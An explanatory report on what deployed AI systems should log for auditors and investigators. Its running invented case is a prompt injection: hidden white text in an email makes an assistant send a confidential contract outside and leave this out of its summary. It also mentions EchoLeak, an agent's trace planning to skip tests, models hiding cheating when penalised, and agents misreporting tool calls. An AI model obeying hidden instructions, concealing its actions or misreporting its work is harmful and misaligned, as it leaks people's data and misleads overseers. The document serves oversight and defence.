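# Standardized usage logs for the oversight of deployed AI

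## What a usage log is and who needs one

A usage log is the stored, time-ordered record of interactions with a deployed AI system. An interaction is one request to the system and everything that follows from it, until the system answers or stops. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is one interaction. So is asking a coding assistant to repair a program, even if the assistant runs commands for forty minutes before it reports back. Software companies have long kept similar logs to find faults and bill customers. A newer idea is that people outside the company could use them too. Auditors could check how a system behaves, investigators could work out why it did harm, and researchers could compare risks across many companies. Whether they can do so depends on what the log contains, which each company still largely decides for itself, within the limits of the law.

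A log holds content and metadata. Content is the text, files and tool results that pass between the user, the model and other software. Metadata is data about that content, such as the time, the model version and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Metadata takes far less space and usually reveals less. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a guide to European rules for companies that use language models in hiring, includes among its compliance questions whether the system logs "metadata only or full payload" (payload means content).

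Several programs may take part in one interaction. The harness is the software between the user and the model. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and passes the results back. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a web browser or a mail service, and an agent is an AI system that acts through tools. A trace is the linked record of one interaction across all these components. Each step in it, such as one model call or one tool call, is a span.

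Much of the disagreement among researchers over logging is about how much of this to record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal, defines activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs of an agent". In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want logs to include all inputs and outputs of the model and of the filters and other code around it.

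### An email assistant leaks a file

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an email assistant. The company rents the assistant's underlying model from a model provider, and a third firm operates the office suite where the assistant works on mail and files. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail. One of the nine messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find a confidential contract and send it to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction, then gives the employee a summary that doesn't mention the contract.

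| Span | What happens | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | The model requests the unread mail | Model provider, deployer |
| 2. Tool call | The office suite returns nine messages | Deployer, tool operator |
| 3. Model call | The model receives the messages and requests a search for the contract | Model provider, deployer |
| 4. Tool call | The office suite returns the contract | Deployer, tool operator |
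| 5. Model call | The model requests an email to the outside address with the contract attached | Model provider, deployer |
| 6. Tool call | The office suite sends the email | Deployer, tool operator |
| 7. Model call | The model writes the summary | Model provider, deployer |

Something very similar was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A vulnerability called EchoLeak let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose the flaw from public information. They could establish that Copilot's defences had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that an investigator would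 need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace to settle this. Even these might leave some doubt, because a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, may not reflect what drove the answer.

### Who holds which part of the record

The deployer, here the employee's company, is best placed to record what happened because its harness is involved in all seven steps. But someone has to configure the harness to log them. If it stores only the request and the final summary, there is no record of the leak.

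A model provider has a limited view of how its models are used. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, and it could not see whether a person later reviewed an action or whether the financial trades Claude ordered were executed. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests, so a provider looking at the email case might well be unable to tell a stolen contract from a security drill with a dummy file. Anthropic could see much more in Claude Code, its own programming product, because it is both provider and deployer there and could follow whole sessions.

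The tool operator knows which account sent a message, when it was sent, and to what address. Unless the harness identifies itself, the operator may not be able to tell that an AI system sent it. *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends combining the deployer's log with the operator's, since the deployer's is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent and the operator's is better for understanding what happened through the tool. Operators also have their own reason to keep these logs, since they can use them to spot abuse of their service.

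Users know which accounts they gave the assistant access to, what their settings were, and what they meant by the request, and these details are sometimes decisive. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log may consist of screen snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details, much as ordinary software asks to send a diagnostic report. The other party to the contract, whose terms have reached a stranger, has no log.

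This scattering was the starting point for *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay the Ada Lovelace Institute published in June 2024. Stein and Dunlop distinguished information on who uses a model, on how people use the applications built on it, and on what harm results, and observed that even the companies involved have only part of it. Later that year, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposed "interconnected" monitoring, which links these kinds of information to one another and then to specific remedies, with governments arranging the exchange. In the email case, that would mean joining the deployer's trace to the record of the outgoing message and to the later complaint, and using the result to change the assistant's safeguards.

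Their evidence is mostly analogy, from drug monitoring and transport accidents, and they concede that accident investigation has cut deaths sharply only in high-income countries. They also acknowledge that no agreement among companies can cover every use, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly released model privately, leaving no large host to collect data from.

### What auditors, investigators and researchers need

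To learn how a system behaves in ordinary use, an auditor needs a representative sample from a complete log. If the auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen interactions and finds no leaks, the true leak rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three (three divided by the sample size). This inference fails if the log is missing interactions where leaks are more likely, for instance because the harness crashed before writing an entry or the deployer switched logging off for some customers.

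The unit of sampling also matters. Anthropic drew its API sample by tool call, and warns that this overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row. For example, if a coding agent makes 40 tool calls per interaction, the email assistant makes 3, and both handle the same number of interactions, the email assistant supplies only 7% of a sample drawn by call.

Investigators, by contrast, need full records of a few interactions. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into flaws in how the developer built the system, circumstances of its use, and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking or misreading an input (a term they say does not imply a human-like mind). Investigating each kind of cause requires different parts of the record. For the leaked contract, the harness's own logs would show whether a filter examined the stranger's message, the prompt would show how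 the harness presented that message to the model, and the reasoning trace might show how the model interpreted it. An investigator who had only times, model versions and token counts would see seven steps with nothing unusual about them.

Full detail is also the only way to learn from a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the office suite had blocked the outgoing email, nobody would have complained, and the log would be the only evidence that the assistant had tried to send it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) says that AI incidents and near misses often come to light only through forensic analysis of logs. It concludes that the logs of systems that can trigger outside actions must record the chain of tools, the parameters and the outputs.

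Researchers who pool data want to know how often assistants of this kind leak files across all the companies that run them, which they can't learn from an audit or an investigation. They don't need the conversations, but they do need comparable counts of incidents and a comparable measure of total use as the denominator. Two companies might each report ten leaks per million "requests", with the first counting interactions and the second counting model calls. If the second company's assistant makes four model calls per interaction, as the invented assistant does, its rate is forty leaks per million interactions, four times the first company's.

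Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could ask for, including the volume of use by industry and region, the intended purpose of requests and the degree of tool use. They note that a breakdown by industry or purpose may show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to withhold these figures even when no one's privacy is at stake.

### Why one log does not easily serve all of them

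Keeping full content only for interactions that an automatic monitor flags saves storage and protects privacy, but auditors can do little with a log that contains only interactions that looked bad. Such a log can also fail investigators. In the email case, the monitor may well miss the hidden instruction for the same reason the assistant's defences did, and the log would then lack the evidence of the attack. Pooling logs across companies favours a few fixed categories that every company can fill in, but the details that solve a particular case, such as how this harness handled white text, rarely fit into them.

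Keeping the full content of everything would satisfy auditors and investigators, but it is the worst option for privacy. An auditor who draws a random sample reads the mail of people who, in nearly all cases, did nothing wrong and came to no harm. Full logs also affect people other than the users. Each of the nine messages in the trace has a sender, who may never have heard of the assistant, let alone agreed to its log.

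Protecting privacy reduces accuracy, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its staff could not manually inspect the underlying data, so they had Claude classify the tool calls and checked the results against internal data where possible. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the figure of 73% of tool calls that appear to have a human in the loop is best read as an upper bound.

How to strike the balance is partly a political question. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers store complete records by default, put redacted versions into incident reports and show investigators more when a case warrants it. Stein and Dunlop are more cautious. They write that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, and they mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That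 narrower rule would probably still cover the email assistant but not a chatbot that someone consults about a divorce. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though it leaves auditors with nothing to sample from a very common kind of use.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of these difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These add up to 216, though the report gives the total as over 250.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted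 the statements by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions.

A method like this can show which obstacles people in the field run into, but not how common they are, and the team did not count how many companies log which information. It also does not provide independent support for Stein and Dunlop, since their work was among the handful of papers the review started from, and Stein commented on a draft.

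The complaints are consistent, subject to that caution. Attendees saw no trusted standards for monitoring, and one described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Several said it was unclear what to measure. They also had trouble logging across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run in different places, as the email assistant's do.

Rao and colleagues call the arrangements for sharing information immature. A developer learns how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use and reports it, and the deployer may not be free to report it. Logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

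One attendee asked whether reviewing system logs could establish that a system is reliable, and how to do it "in a privacy preserving manner". Replacing names with pseudonymous identifiers, codes that lead back to a person only through separately held information, only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider work out who the user was. Attendees also repeatedly raised cost, especially for long agent tasks. They did not settle how monitoring differs from an audit, which matters because the two can require different samples from the same log.

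Work from the following month suggests little had changed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the collection of application-usage data, including activity logs, as inconsistent and rarely standardised, and they list linking usage data to real-world impacts as an unsolved problem. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write that the field also still lacks a standardised procedure for analysing logs, so they offer their own in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

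## What to record for each interaction

Log analysis cannot recover a detail that nobody stored, but storing more details costs money and reduces privacy, so each field needs a reason to be in the log. Ezell and colleagues offer the most systematic way to find these reasons, which is to work back from the possible causes of an incident.

### Working back from the cause

The approach comes from accident investigation. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System traces an unsafe act to the conditions around it, then to supervision, and finally to the organisation. Ezell and colleagues build a similar chain for AI agents from system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

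System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the harness (which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding) and the system prompt (instructions that a developer places before every conversation). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

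Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across in a particular use. For example, a customer-support agent might normally look up a customer's past orders but give generic advice when it reaches a limit on lookups.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures to observe, understand, decide and act. A coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, choose to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling.

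One incident can have causes of every kind, each with its own remedy. In the email case from the previous section, a stranger sent a hidden instruction, the harness let it through, and the model followed it. The company could keep strangers' mail away from the assistant, change the harness, or look for a model that resists such instructions better.

Ezell and colleagues match 18 kinds of information to these causes. Nine are relevant only to context: the user's prompt, outside information such as web pages, and seven details about the tools. Four are relevant only to system factors, including the system prompt and the harness's own logs. Only five are relevant to cognitive errors, and they are also relevant to the other causes: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, log metadata, the system's settings, and access to the model itself. The settings and model access are mainly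 useful for re-running the incident.

The matching seems too strict in one respect, because the inputs matter for cognitive errors too. For example, showing that a model misread an email requires having the email.

### The fields, group by group

Identity fields record who started an interaction and on whose authority the system acted. In the email assistant's case, these are the employee, the employer, and the assistant itself, which worked through the employee's account. Ezell and colleagues ask for anonymised user and session identifiers. In practice these need to be pseudonymous, so that someone can warn the employee afterwards. User identifiers also help connect the parts of an attack that spans several interactions. Monday's email might plant an instruction in the assistant's memory that takes effect on Thursday, and without user identifiers the two events would look unrelated in the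 log. This group of fields is among the most sensitive because it links everything else in the record to a person.

Timestamps put the steps in order and let an investigator match the deployer's log to the office suite's. If the two companies' clocks differ by three seconds, the email may appear to have been sent before the model's request to send it. The employee's location can determine which law applies, and some tools give different results in different countries. Recording the country is usually enough for both purposes, and a more precise location starts to reveal the employee's movements.

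Each record needs the exact model version so that investigators can check whether a fault belongs to one release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became overly flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. If every record includes the version, an investigator can at least compare interactions before and after a change. The system prompt, the harness and the filters also need version numbers, since a deployer can change any of them without touching the model. Version numbers reveal almost nothing about users. A system prompt may be a trade secret, but the log can hold its version number while the company keeps the text elsewhere.

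A language model usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates, and its sampling settings control that draw. The temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and the seed is the number that starts the random draw. Neither setting is sensitive. Even with the same seed, a model may not repeat its answer word for word on different hardware, but an investigator who knows the temperature can run the email case 100 times and count the leaks. Leaking the contract in 97 runs is a different problem from leaking it in 3. If the settings are missing, the investigator can't tell how closely the re-run resembles the original.

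Inputs are everything the model received: the request, the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any stored memories and whatever the harness fetched. The log should hold them as the harness presented them to the model. If the model read an employee's email, for example, a link to the mailbox isn't enough. The employee may delete the message, and white text on a white background, which a person can't see in the mailbox, may have reached the model as ordinary plain text. Inputs are the most sensitive group of records, and much of their content is other people's words. But an investigator can't establish where a bad instruction came from without them, and no other group can replace them.

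Outputs show what the system told the user and what it tried to do. A chatbot without tools can cause harm only through its outputs, for example by giving someone dangerous medical advice. Outputs are about as sensitive as inputs, which they often repeat. The output record should include attempted actions even if the harness blocked them, since a blocked action may be a near miss.

An agent affects the world through tool calls. Ezell and colleagues want a record of each call, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example). They also want a record of any usage instructions the tool supplied, since attackers can hide commands there. The record should also include whether the agent got access through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. Permissions should be logged so that reviewers can check whether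 the assistant could have done its job with less access. The assistant had to read mail to summarise it, but it didn't need to send any. Parameters can be as private as messages, since a search term may name an illness. The log should include which credential the agent used but not the password or key, because a thief who got hold of the log could use it.

Ezell and colleagues also want a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve with each call. Because this is an interpretation, it seems better to keep it in the investigator's notes than in the record.

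The log has to include the messages a filter passed as well as those it blocked, so that reviewers can tell whether a safeguard failed or never ran. Ideally, each entry also includes the filter's score and threshold. An attacker who obtained these could keep messages just under the threshold. Filter decisions can also be sensitive for users, because a self-harm flag attached to someone's identifier is a kind of medical record, and such flags are often wrong.

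The approval field records who approved an action, when, and what was on their screen. If the screen showed only "Send message?" without the recipient, the approval is weak evidence that the reviewer knew what they were agreeing to. Employers could use approval times to judge how fast their staff work, so employees have some reason to dislike this field. But without it, a company can't tell whether a mistake came from a reckless assistant, a careless reviewer, or an approval step that didn't give the reviewer enough information to judge the action.

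Errors include crashes, time-outs and refused connections. They explain behaviour that otherwise looks like bad judgement, as with the support agent that had run out of lookups. Error messages sometimes quote the data that caused them, but otherwise reveal little. Each record should also include how the interaction ended, so that a crash doesn't look like a finished task.

Auditors can't learn everything they need from individual records. Unequal treatment of men and women, for example, only shows up across many interactions, and only if someone knows the users' sex. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects and found that practitioners did not log measures of fairness. Adding sex or ethnicity to every usage log would make such audits possible but would also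 make a breach far more dangerous. A separate test with volunteers may be better.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace can be the only evidence of why a system did something. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Without the trace, the agent's actions might have looked like the result of a bug. In the email case, the trace might show whether the model was fooled or knowingly complied. Marking outside text more clearly might keep a model from being fooled, but would probably do little to stop one from knowingly complying.

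The main objection is that the trace may be misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint to a prompt, pointing towards a particular answer. The models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their traces. An instruction hidden in an email could likewise steer a model without appearing in its trace.

A reasoning trace can also misrepresent when a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) on seven reasoning benchmarks, comparing when each model had internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in its trace. The two points often did not match, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and benchmark questions are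 very different from office tasks, so the result may not carry over to the strongest agents.

However, there is a general reason to expect problems with reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 rewarded correct final answers, largely regardless of what the trace contained. Such training encourages text that helps the model reach the answer, even if that text isn't a valid derivation of it.

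However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. A long agent task may meet this condition more often than a quick question does, but the email case is simple enough that the model may or may not need the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that the reasoning in a trace influences the output, but that models do not acknowledge the influence. Asking the model for its reasons later is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the trace.

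*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence should test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, and report the result. An investigator of the email case could re-run it many times with the hidden text removed. If the leaks stop, the text caused them, regardless of what the trace contains. The investigator could then put the text back, delete the sentence in the trace where the model adopts the instruction, and check whether the model still searches for the contract. Both tests need the full inputs, but only the second needs the trace, so a company that can keep only one of the two should keep the inputs.

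Privacy is another argument against storing traces. They repeat private material from the inputs and can also contain guesses about the user, such as that an employee who asks about parental leave is pregnant. The employee may never see that guess, but it stays in the log. Providers also worry that a competitor could train its own model on leaked traces.

If a developer trains its models to avoid whatever its log reviewers dislike in the stored traces, the traces could become unreliable evidence for later investigations. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

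Some researchers prefer structured records to free text. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a form with set fields for the system's claims, the evidence it offered, what it tested, what failed, what was missing and the verdict that followed. An auditor could then search for every action that went ahead without the necessary evidence. The form does not measure how good the reasoning was.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a check on whether agents honestly report their own tool calls. A separate program intercepts the calls and compares them with the agent's reports. It can catch calls that the agent invented, left out, or reported with the wrong tool or inputs. If an agent reports that it ruled out a network fault, the intercepted calls show whether the agent ever looked for one. It is harder to judge whether the agent's stated intention was correct, so the paper relies on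 expert ratings of a random sample of 50 steps.

*Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force for a common record of agent conversations, includes a similar idea. One of its goals is to expose inconsistencies between reasoning traces and actions. This is probably the safest use of a trace, because an investigator can treat the trace as one more output and check it against what the tools recorded.

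### Four lists compared

*Visibility into AI Agents*, the oldest of the four proposals compared here, offers a list of options. It suggests separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning, self-critique and memory. It also describes an "agent card", a document attached to an agent's identifier that can state the agent's goals, its permissions, its underlying model and the people responsible for it. The level of detail can range from summaries of an agent's behaviour to a complete record, depending on the risk. The paper leaves open how much of this governments should require.

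Two newer lists date from 2026. In May, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents, with contributors from companies, universities and governments. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. It makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers for adapting it to their setting and protecting it. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them must keep their records consistent.

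A draft released in August proposes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report AI security incidents to one another in confidence. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a starting point for discussion, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of an industry alliance. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to preserve evidence including prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance.

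| Field group | Ezell and colleagues | SAFE draft, as Axios reports it | Singapore auditability principle | *Visibility into AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and session | Anonymised user and session identifiers | Identities | Under a separate principle on identity | Agent identifiers, optionally with user and developer |
| Time and place | Both | Not listed | Not listed | Running time |
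| Versions | Exact model and system version, change logs | Not listed | Not listed | Underlying system, changes to the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and seed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Inputs | All, for every component | Prompts | Inputs, and how retrieved information influenced decisions | "Certain" inputs |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Unclear ("agent traces") | Yes, including rejected plans | As an option |
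| Outputs | All, for every component | Unclear ("agent traces") | Outputs and outcomes | "Certain" outputs |
| Tool calls | Calls, results, tool state, means of access | Tool calls, permissions, credentials | Calls and parameters | Tools used and their outputs, permissions |
| Filter decisions | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Human approvals | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
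| Errors | Tool errors and their causes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All four lists include inputs and tool calls, but otherwise they differ a lot, partly because they serve different purposes. SAFE's list covers evidence that companies must preserve from an incident, which is of little use if the company never recorded that evidence. The list's term "agent traces" is also ambiguous. It could mean the linked record of all the steps or the model's reasoning text, so a company might delete the reasoning and still believe it had complied.

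The Singapore principle calls for the most detail about reasoning: rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Both would be ideal for the email case. But given the experiments with hints, a reasoning trace can't reliably supply either, and the principle includes no other method for obtaining them.

None of the lists has a field for human approvals, which is surprising because so many safeguards for agents depend on them. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE's reviews would cover "human operations", so reviewers would presumably want records of approvals. It's also odd that the lists other than Ezell and colleagues' have so few fields for versions and settings, since these are easy to record and nearly harmless.

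None of the lists is a technical format. ISO/IEC 24970, an international text on AI logging, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source system for recording traces, come closer to being one. The EU's AI Act legally requires certain high-risk systems to log a minimum set of fields.

### The email assistant's record, written out

A full record of the invented email case would begin with the fields that apply to the whole interaction.

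| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interaction and session | I-4471, in session S-93 |
| User | U-208 (a separate directory links the code to a name) |
| Time and place | 3 March 2026, 09:14:02 to 09:14:26 UTC; Ireland |
| Versions | Model 4.1.2; system prompt 12; harness 3.8; incoming filter 2.2; outgoing filter 1.9 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; seed 51893 |
| Permissions | Read mail, send mail and read files, through the employee's account |
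| Request | "Summarise my unread mail" |
| Ending | Completed, no errors |

Then come the seven spans. The real log would hold the complete text wherever this table describes it.

| Span | What went in | Reasoning trace | What came out | Filters and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | System prompt, request, list of tools | "I need the unread messages first." | Call to list unread mail | None |
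| 2. Tool call | Inbox, unread only | None | Nine messages | Incoming filter scored message 6 at 0.11; it blocks at 0.80 |
| 3. Model call | All of the above, with the messages as plain text | "Message 6 asks for the Harlow contract to go to the reviewers. I'll find it." | Call to search files | None |
| 4. Tool call | Search term "Harlow contract" | None | One file of 14 pages, marked confidential | None |
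| 5. Model call | All of the above | "This is the contract that message 6 asks for." | Call to send mail | None |
| 6. Tool call | An outside address, with the contract attached | None | Email sent | Outgoing filter found no malware; the harness asks for approval only above ten recipients |
| 7. Model call | All of the above | "Now I'll write the summary." | Summary of eight messages | None |

This record points to several faults. The harness turned the messages into plain text, so nothing in the model's input showed that the instruction in message 6 was invisible to the employee. The incoming filter examined the message but gave it a very low score. The outgoing filter checked for malware but ignored the "confidential" mark, and the approval rule covered mass mailings but not a message to a single stranger. The company could fix any of these faults without deciding whether the trace accurately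 explains why the model complied.

A metadata-only version keeps the identifiers, times, versions, settings and permissions from the first table, and reduces the spans to this:

| Span | Start | Step | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Model call | 1,900 tokens in, 40 out | OK |
| 2 | 09:14:04 | List mail | 9 items | OK, filter passed |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Model call | 9,400 tokens in, 130 out | OK |
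| 4 | 09:14:09 | Search files | 1 item | OK |
| 5 | 09:14:11 | Model call | 18,530 tokens in, 160 out | OK |
| 6 | 09:14:15 | Send mail | 1 item | OK, filter passed |
| 7 | 09:14:17 | Model call | 18,730 tokens in, 310 out | OK |

This is still somewhat useful because it includes the tool names. An investigator can see that the assistant sent an email 13 seconds after it started, and can look for every other interaction in which it searched the files and then sent an email. But most of the important questions remain unanswered.

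| Question | Full record | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant send an email? | Yes | Yes |
| What did it send, and to whom? | The contract, to an outside address | Unknown |
| Did the employee ask for this? | No | Unknown |
| Where did the instruction come from? | Hidden text in message 6 | Unknown |
| Why did the filters miss it? | A low score on the way in, a malware check only on the way out | Unknown |
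| How did the model interpret the instruction? | As a request to carry out, if the trace is reliable | Unknown |
| Did the summary leave out the email? | Yes | Unknown |

The metadata would be considerably more useful if it also recorded whether the recipient was outside the company and whether the attachment was marked confidential. Together, these two small additions would identify this interaction as a probable leak without revealing the text of anyone's mail, but someone would still need to read message 6 to explain it.

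### What goes in the report and what stays in storage

Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones in storage, and they apply the same split to other information. A report would also include the exact model and system version, harmless settings such as the temperature, and links to public documentation. For each tool, it would describe what the tool can do, what access it needs and what data it collects about users.

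Besides the complete logs, the company would store its internal documentation, a log of changes to each version, and the details of each exchange with a tool, and would provide them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the system itself, in the version and environment in which the incident happened. The provider would therefore have to keep old versions available, since a record of temperature and seed is useless if nobody can run the model.

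For the email case, the report could record that an outside message contained hidden instructions, that the assistant sent a confidential file to a stranger, and which versions of the model, harness and filters were in use. The employee's other eight messages would stay in storage. It is less clear whether the report should include the text of message 6. Publishing it would threaten hardly anyone's privacy, since the attacker wrote it. Other companies could use it to test their own filters, but other attackers could use it too.

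Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default initial period and extend it if an investigation requires. They would also allow longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's accounts, or views material about weapons. Longer storage is probably also justified for an assistant that can send a company's files to anyone.

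They acknowledge an obvious gap in their scheme. A thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, a contract by which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for such contracts could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse by the customer. Those rules would do little in the email case, where the customer is a respectable company with good reasons for wanting confidentiality and the attacker is someone else. If the company has such a contract with its model provider, the only complete record of the leak is the one its own harness keeps.

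## Where logs are captured and in what format

The email assistant's interaction took 24 seconds and passed through software belonging to three companies. Someone could record it at the model provider's API, in the harness, at a network gateway or on the tool server, and each would produce a different log.

### Four capture points

Most model APIs keep no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time. By the last call, the input contains the employee's request, all nine messages, the contract and the model's instruction to send it. A provider that stored only this call would have a nearly complete record of what happened. It may also have the full reasoning trace, which some providers give customers only as a summary. But the provider learns about the tools only from what the harness passes back. If the harness reported that the email had gone out when the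 mail server had refused it, the provider's log would contain the same error. The provider also can't record filters or approval screens that the deployer runs on its own machines.

The harness is the natural place to record those. However, a bug in the harness can corrupt both the interaction and the log, and logging may start too late. For example, if this assistant's harness logs the emails only after converting them to plain text, the log won't show that the instruction was hidden.

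A network gateway is a server that a company's outgoing traffic passes through. It works without any change to the harness, so it can also reveal assistants that staff installed without telling anyone. For each of the seven calls, it can record the time, destination and size. Encryption normally hides the content. A company can set its gateway to decrypt the traffic, but this also exposes much else that its employees send. The gateway doesn't record what happens inside the harness, and it records nothing if the office suite's operator runs the harness in its own data centre.

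The tool server is the program that carries out the tool calls, in this case at the office suite. Its log shows which mailbox and file the assistant opened and whether the email was sent. The server also holds the stranger's message in its original formatting, which is the best evidence that the employee couldn't see the instruction, but it doesn't have the employee's request.

A company that can keep only one log should probably keep the harness log. A different company writes the tool server log, so it is a good check on the harness log.

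### Joining the pieces

To connect these logs, the harness can give each interaction a long random number, called a trace identifier, when it starts. Each span gets its own identifier and records the identifier of the span that caused it. Software can then determine which step led to which, even if the companies' clocks are out of sync.

The harness sends these numbers in a header (a labelled field in a web request) with every call. Under the World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard, the header contains 32 hexadecimal digits for the trace, 16 for the calling span, and a flag showing whether the caller is keeping a record. If the office suite stores the header, an investigator can search both companies' logs for the same number and find the outgoing email in each.

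The standard doesn't require outside companies to store the number, and many services ignore it or start a new trace. They have some reason to, because a caller can put any number in the header, including one copied from someone else's trace. As a fallback, the harness can store the request identifier that the model provider or office suite returns with each answer. The investigator then has to ask each company for the records under that company's identifier, which is slower but needs no prior agreement.

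A trace identifier covers only one interaction, so connecting the parts of an attack that spans several still takes a user or session identifier.

### What falls through

Long chains of companies create the hardest gap to close. The office suite's file search might itself use a language model from a fourth company. The employer's log would show a single "search files" span regardless of what happened inside it, and the employer might not know that the fourth company has a log it could request.

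Sampling also leaves gaps, because monitoring software often keeps only a fraction of traces to save money. If it picks them at random when the interaction starts, an auditor still gets a fair sample, but at a rate of 1% the company has a 99% chance of losing the record of the leak. Some software waits until the end and keeps the traces that were slow or contained errors. That would probably miss the leak, because every step succeeded. Independent sampling makes it harder to join the companies' logs. If the employer, the model provider and the office suite each keep a random 10% of traces, all three will have a record of only one interaction in 1,000. The flag in the header can prevent this if the other companies follow it.

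Logs also cut long fields short. Suppose the limit is 10,000 characters. The 9,400-token input that contained the stranger's email is about 37,600 characters long, at roughly four characters per token. The system prompt and tool descriptions take up nearly 8,000 characters, so if the nine messages are of similar length, the log ends partway through the first and omits message 6. A log should at least record the original length so readers know text is missing. Companies can avoid the problem by storing long text separately and putting only its address in the span.

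Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer bypasses the provider's API and usually the gateway too. The harness can still write a log, but the user can turn off logging or edit the log. The user doesn't control the tool server's log, but a model that only writes text makes no tool calls for the server to record.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's open-source software collects traces, measurements and logs and passes them to whichever monitoring product a company uses. Its semantic conventions are shared names for the details in a span. These have long covered web requests and database queries. But traditional tracing had no span for an agent's work, as the database company Greptime (2026) points out. The newer conventions for generative AI add operations such as a model call ("chat"), a tool call ("execute_tool") and the creation of an agent ("create_agent").

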